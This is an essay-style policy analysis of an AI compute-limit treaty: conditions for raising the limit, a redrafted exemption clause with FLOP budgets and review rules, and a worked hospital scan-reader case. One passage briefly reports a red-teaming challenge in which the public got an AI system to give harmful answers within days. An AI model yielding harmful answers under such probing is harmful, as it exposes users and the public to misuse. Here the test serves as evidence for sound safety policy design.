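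A rigid treaty can also lose members. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences and had no temporary escape clause, and the United States withdrew in 2002. Such a clause probably wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal, because the United States wanted lasting defences. Similarly, an exemption for hospitals wouldn't keep a government in an AI treaty if that government feared a rival was about to overtake it.

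### Raising the limit for everyone

Finke analyses a different approach, in which the limit rises for everyone once the parties meet agreed conditions. A good condition should:

- track the real danger, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper (accuracy);
- leave little doubt about whether the parties have met it (verifiability);
- leave governments enough control over their own affairs (sovereignty);
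- resemble something that has worked in earlier treaties (precedent).

Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. On these criteria, the main options score as follows:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events let a member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
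| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Governments create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations progress enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety and preparation is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Raising a treaty's limit after the first result would have been too soon. If the condition were based on incidents instead, someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause them deliberately.

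No condition does well on every criterion, so Finke recommends giving governments time to write better ones. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long, so members would have some time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

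This approach gives nobody a reason to call a general model "medical", because everyone gets the same limit on the same day. But the hospital group would have to wait until large models in general were safer, even if its own scan reader was never dangerous.

The fixed end date is also risky. Unlike an expiring exemption, which ends the exempt work, an expiring halt lets everyone start again. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke recognises part of this problem, noting that developers who expected the agreement to end could prepare for a burst of training, and that companies would lobby over renewal. Keeping the limit until the parties agreed to raise it would be safer, but any one government could then prolong the halt indefinitely, which would make others less willing to sign.

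A treaty could use general conditions for the main limit and a narrow exemption in the meantime.

### A redrafted Article IV(4)

The original clause lets the treaty's technical body permit training runs of any size for activities that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. Much of the invented redraft below comes from the inhaler rules in UNEP's handbook.

1. **Purposes.** The technical body may permit training above the limits only for models that diagnose disease, drive vehicles or test the safety of other AI systems. Adding a purpose requires an amendment to the treaty.
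2. **Budget.** All exempt runs together may use no more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year. Each year the technical body divides the budget by its estimate of how much training efficiency has improved. Unused FLOP do not carry over.
3. **Expiry.** Permission to train and use an exempt model ends after two years. The holder may apply again but gets no preference.
4. **Review.** Five reviewers assess each application. None may have taken money from an AI developer in the previous three years. The technical body may approve less than they recommend but never more. The United States and China keep their vetoes.
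5. **Publication.** The technical body publishes every decision, the FLOP granted and its reasons. It may withhold trade secrets and dangerous technical details.
6. **Burden of proof.** The applicant must show that no existing model or smaller run would meet the need. It must also give good evidence that the new model won't exceed existing ones in general ability. The technical body tests the model during training and stops the run if it does.

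The last rule covers both what the model can do and what it is for. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) instead proposes that a trade policy with mixed motives should qualify for an exception if its main aim is a permitted one. That test is reasonable for a health rule that also protects local firms. Under an AI halt, though, it would allow a general model built mainly for patients, which could be just as dangerous as one built for programmers.

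### One application under both versions

Suppose a hospital group and an AI company ask to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ordinary limit. Their model would read scans, answer patients' questions and write software for the hospital's record system.

Under the original clause, the Director-General could accept this as medical technology. If the application passed the remaining approvals, the group could train the whole model and use it indefinitely. The technical body could pause training if it found worrying abilities, but it might not be worried by programming skill in a model meant to write software.

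Under the redraft, the reviewers consider each task separately. Writing software for hospital records isn't a listed purpose, so they reject that part. They also reject the part for answering patients' questions, because the group's own trials show that an existing model does this well enough.

The case for the scan reader is stronger. The group has already trained small versions within the ordinary limits. One trained with 10²² FLOP missed 12 percent of tumours, and one trained with 10²³ FLOP missed 9 percent. The reviewers expect a miss rate of about 7 percent at the ordinary limit and 6 percent at the requested size. If the hospitals scan 100,000 people with tumours a year, the larger model would detect tumours in about 1,000 more of them. The reviewers recommend approving a model that only reads scans.

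| | Original clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may do | All three tasks | Read scans |
| Size of run | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30% of the first year's budget |
| Permission to use it | No end date | Two years, then a new application |
| Proof of need | None required | Required for each task |
| If it becomes good at programming | Technical body may pause training | Run stops if its general ability exceeds existing models' |
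| Published reasons | None required | Required |

If the group had applied only for the scan reader, it would probably have won approval under either version. If the larger run were expected to find only ten more tumours, the reviewers would probably tell the group to stay within the ordinary limit, but under the original clause nobody would have to ask whether the extra computing power was worthwhile.

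### Objections to the redraft

Reviews might be too slow for AI. The ozone process took about a year, and a similar wait could leave a safety team unable to fix a dangerous fault in a model already in use. Delay would matter less for scan readers, because training methods would improve while the group waited, bringing the compute it needed closer to the ordinary limit. To answer this objection, the redraft needs only an emergency allowance for urgent repairs, similar to the ozone treaty's 20-tonne allowance. The Director-General could control a yearly reserve of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too small for a large new model but five times the limit for retraining an old one.

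Many of the best reviewers would have worked for the companies they were judging. Banning recent employees would help, but it would also exclude much of the available expertise. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first pay for the technical body. These reviewers wouldn't depend on company fees, but they might not want to upset two governments with large AI industries. The burden of proof makes it easier for a reviewer who doesn't understand an application to refuse it, but it doesn't stop a reviewer who wants to please the applicant. Published reasons would make obvious favouritism easier to spot, but the redraft still only partly survives this objection.

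A FLOP budget also has trouble with improvements in training methods. If efficiency tripled each year, the budget would fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, enough for one run just above the ordinary limit. After three years, nobody could use the exemption to train a new model above that limit. This might be acceptable, because scan readers would also need less computing power. But if the technical body estimated a threefold yearly gain and the true figure was tenfold, the smaller budget would achieve about 11 times as much after two years as the original did at the start. Testing models during training might catch the most capable ones, but a FLOP budget can't do this reliably by itself.

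Another objection is that the original clause is already strict, because Washington and Beijing can each veto any exemption. If the two governments distrusted each other, they might approve nothing, and the redraft would make little difference. But if they got along, China might approve American medical models in return for approval of Chinese driving models. Rosendorff and Milner note that a government easily captured by industry would prefer an escape clause that is easier to invoke, and both governments would be under pressure from AI companies. Under the original, either government can also use its veto to keep an existing exemption in place. Under the redraft, the exemption ends automatically unless the technical body approves a new application, so a veto can only help to end it. The redraft would therefore still help, though it would matter most when the two governments were on good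 terms.

The most serious problem is that companies could avoid the redraft by using easier routes. The hospital's AI partner could retrain an existing general model within the draft's limits, or just give it better tools. A stricter clause would make these routes more attractive, much as the burden of using GATT's escape clause encouraged governments to use antidumping duties instead. To fix this, negotiators would also have to tighten the rules on retraining and running existing models. Banning exemptions altogether would have the same problem, because even applicants with a good case would have to look for another route.
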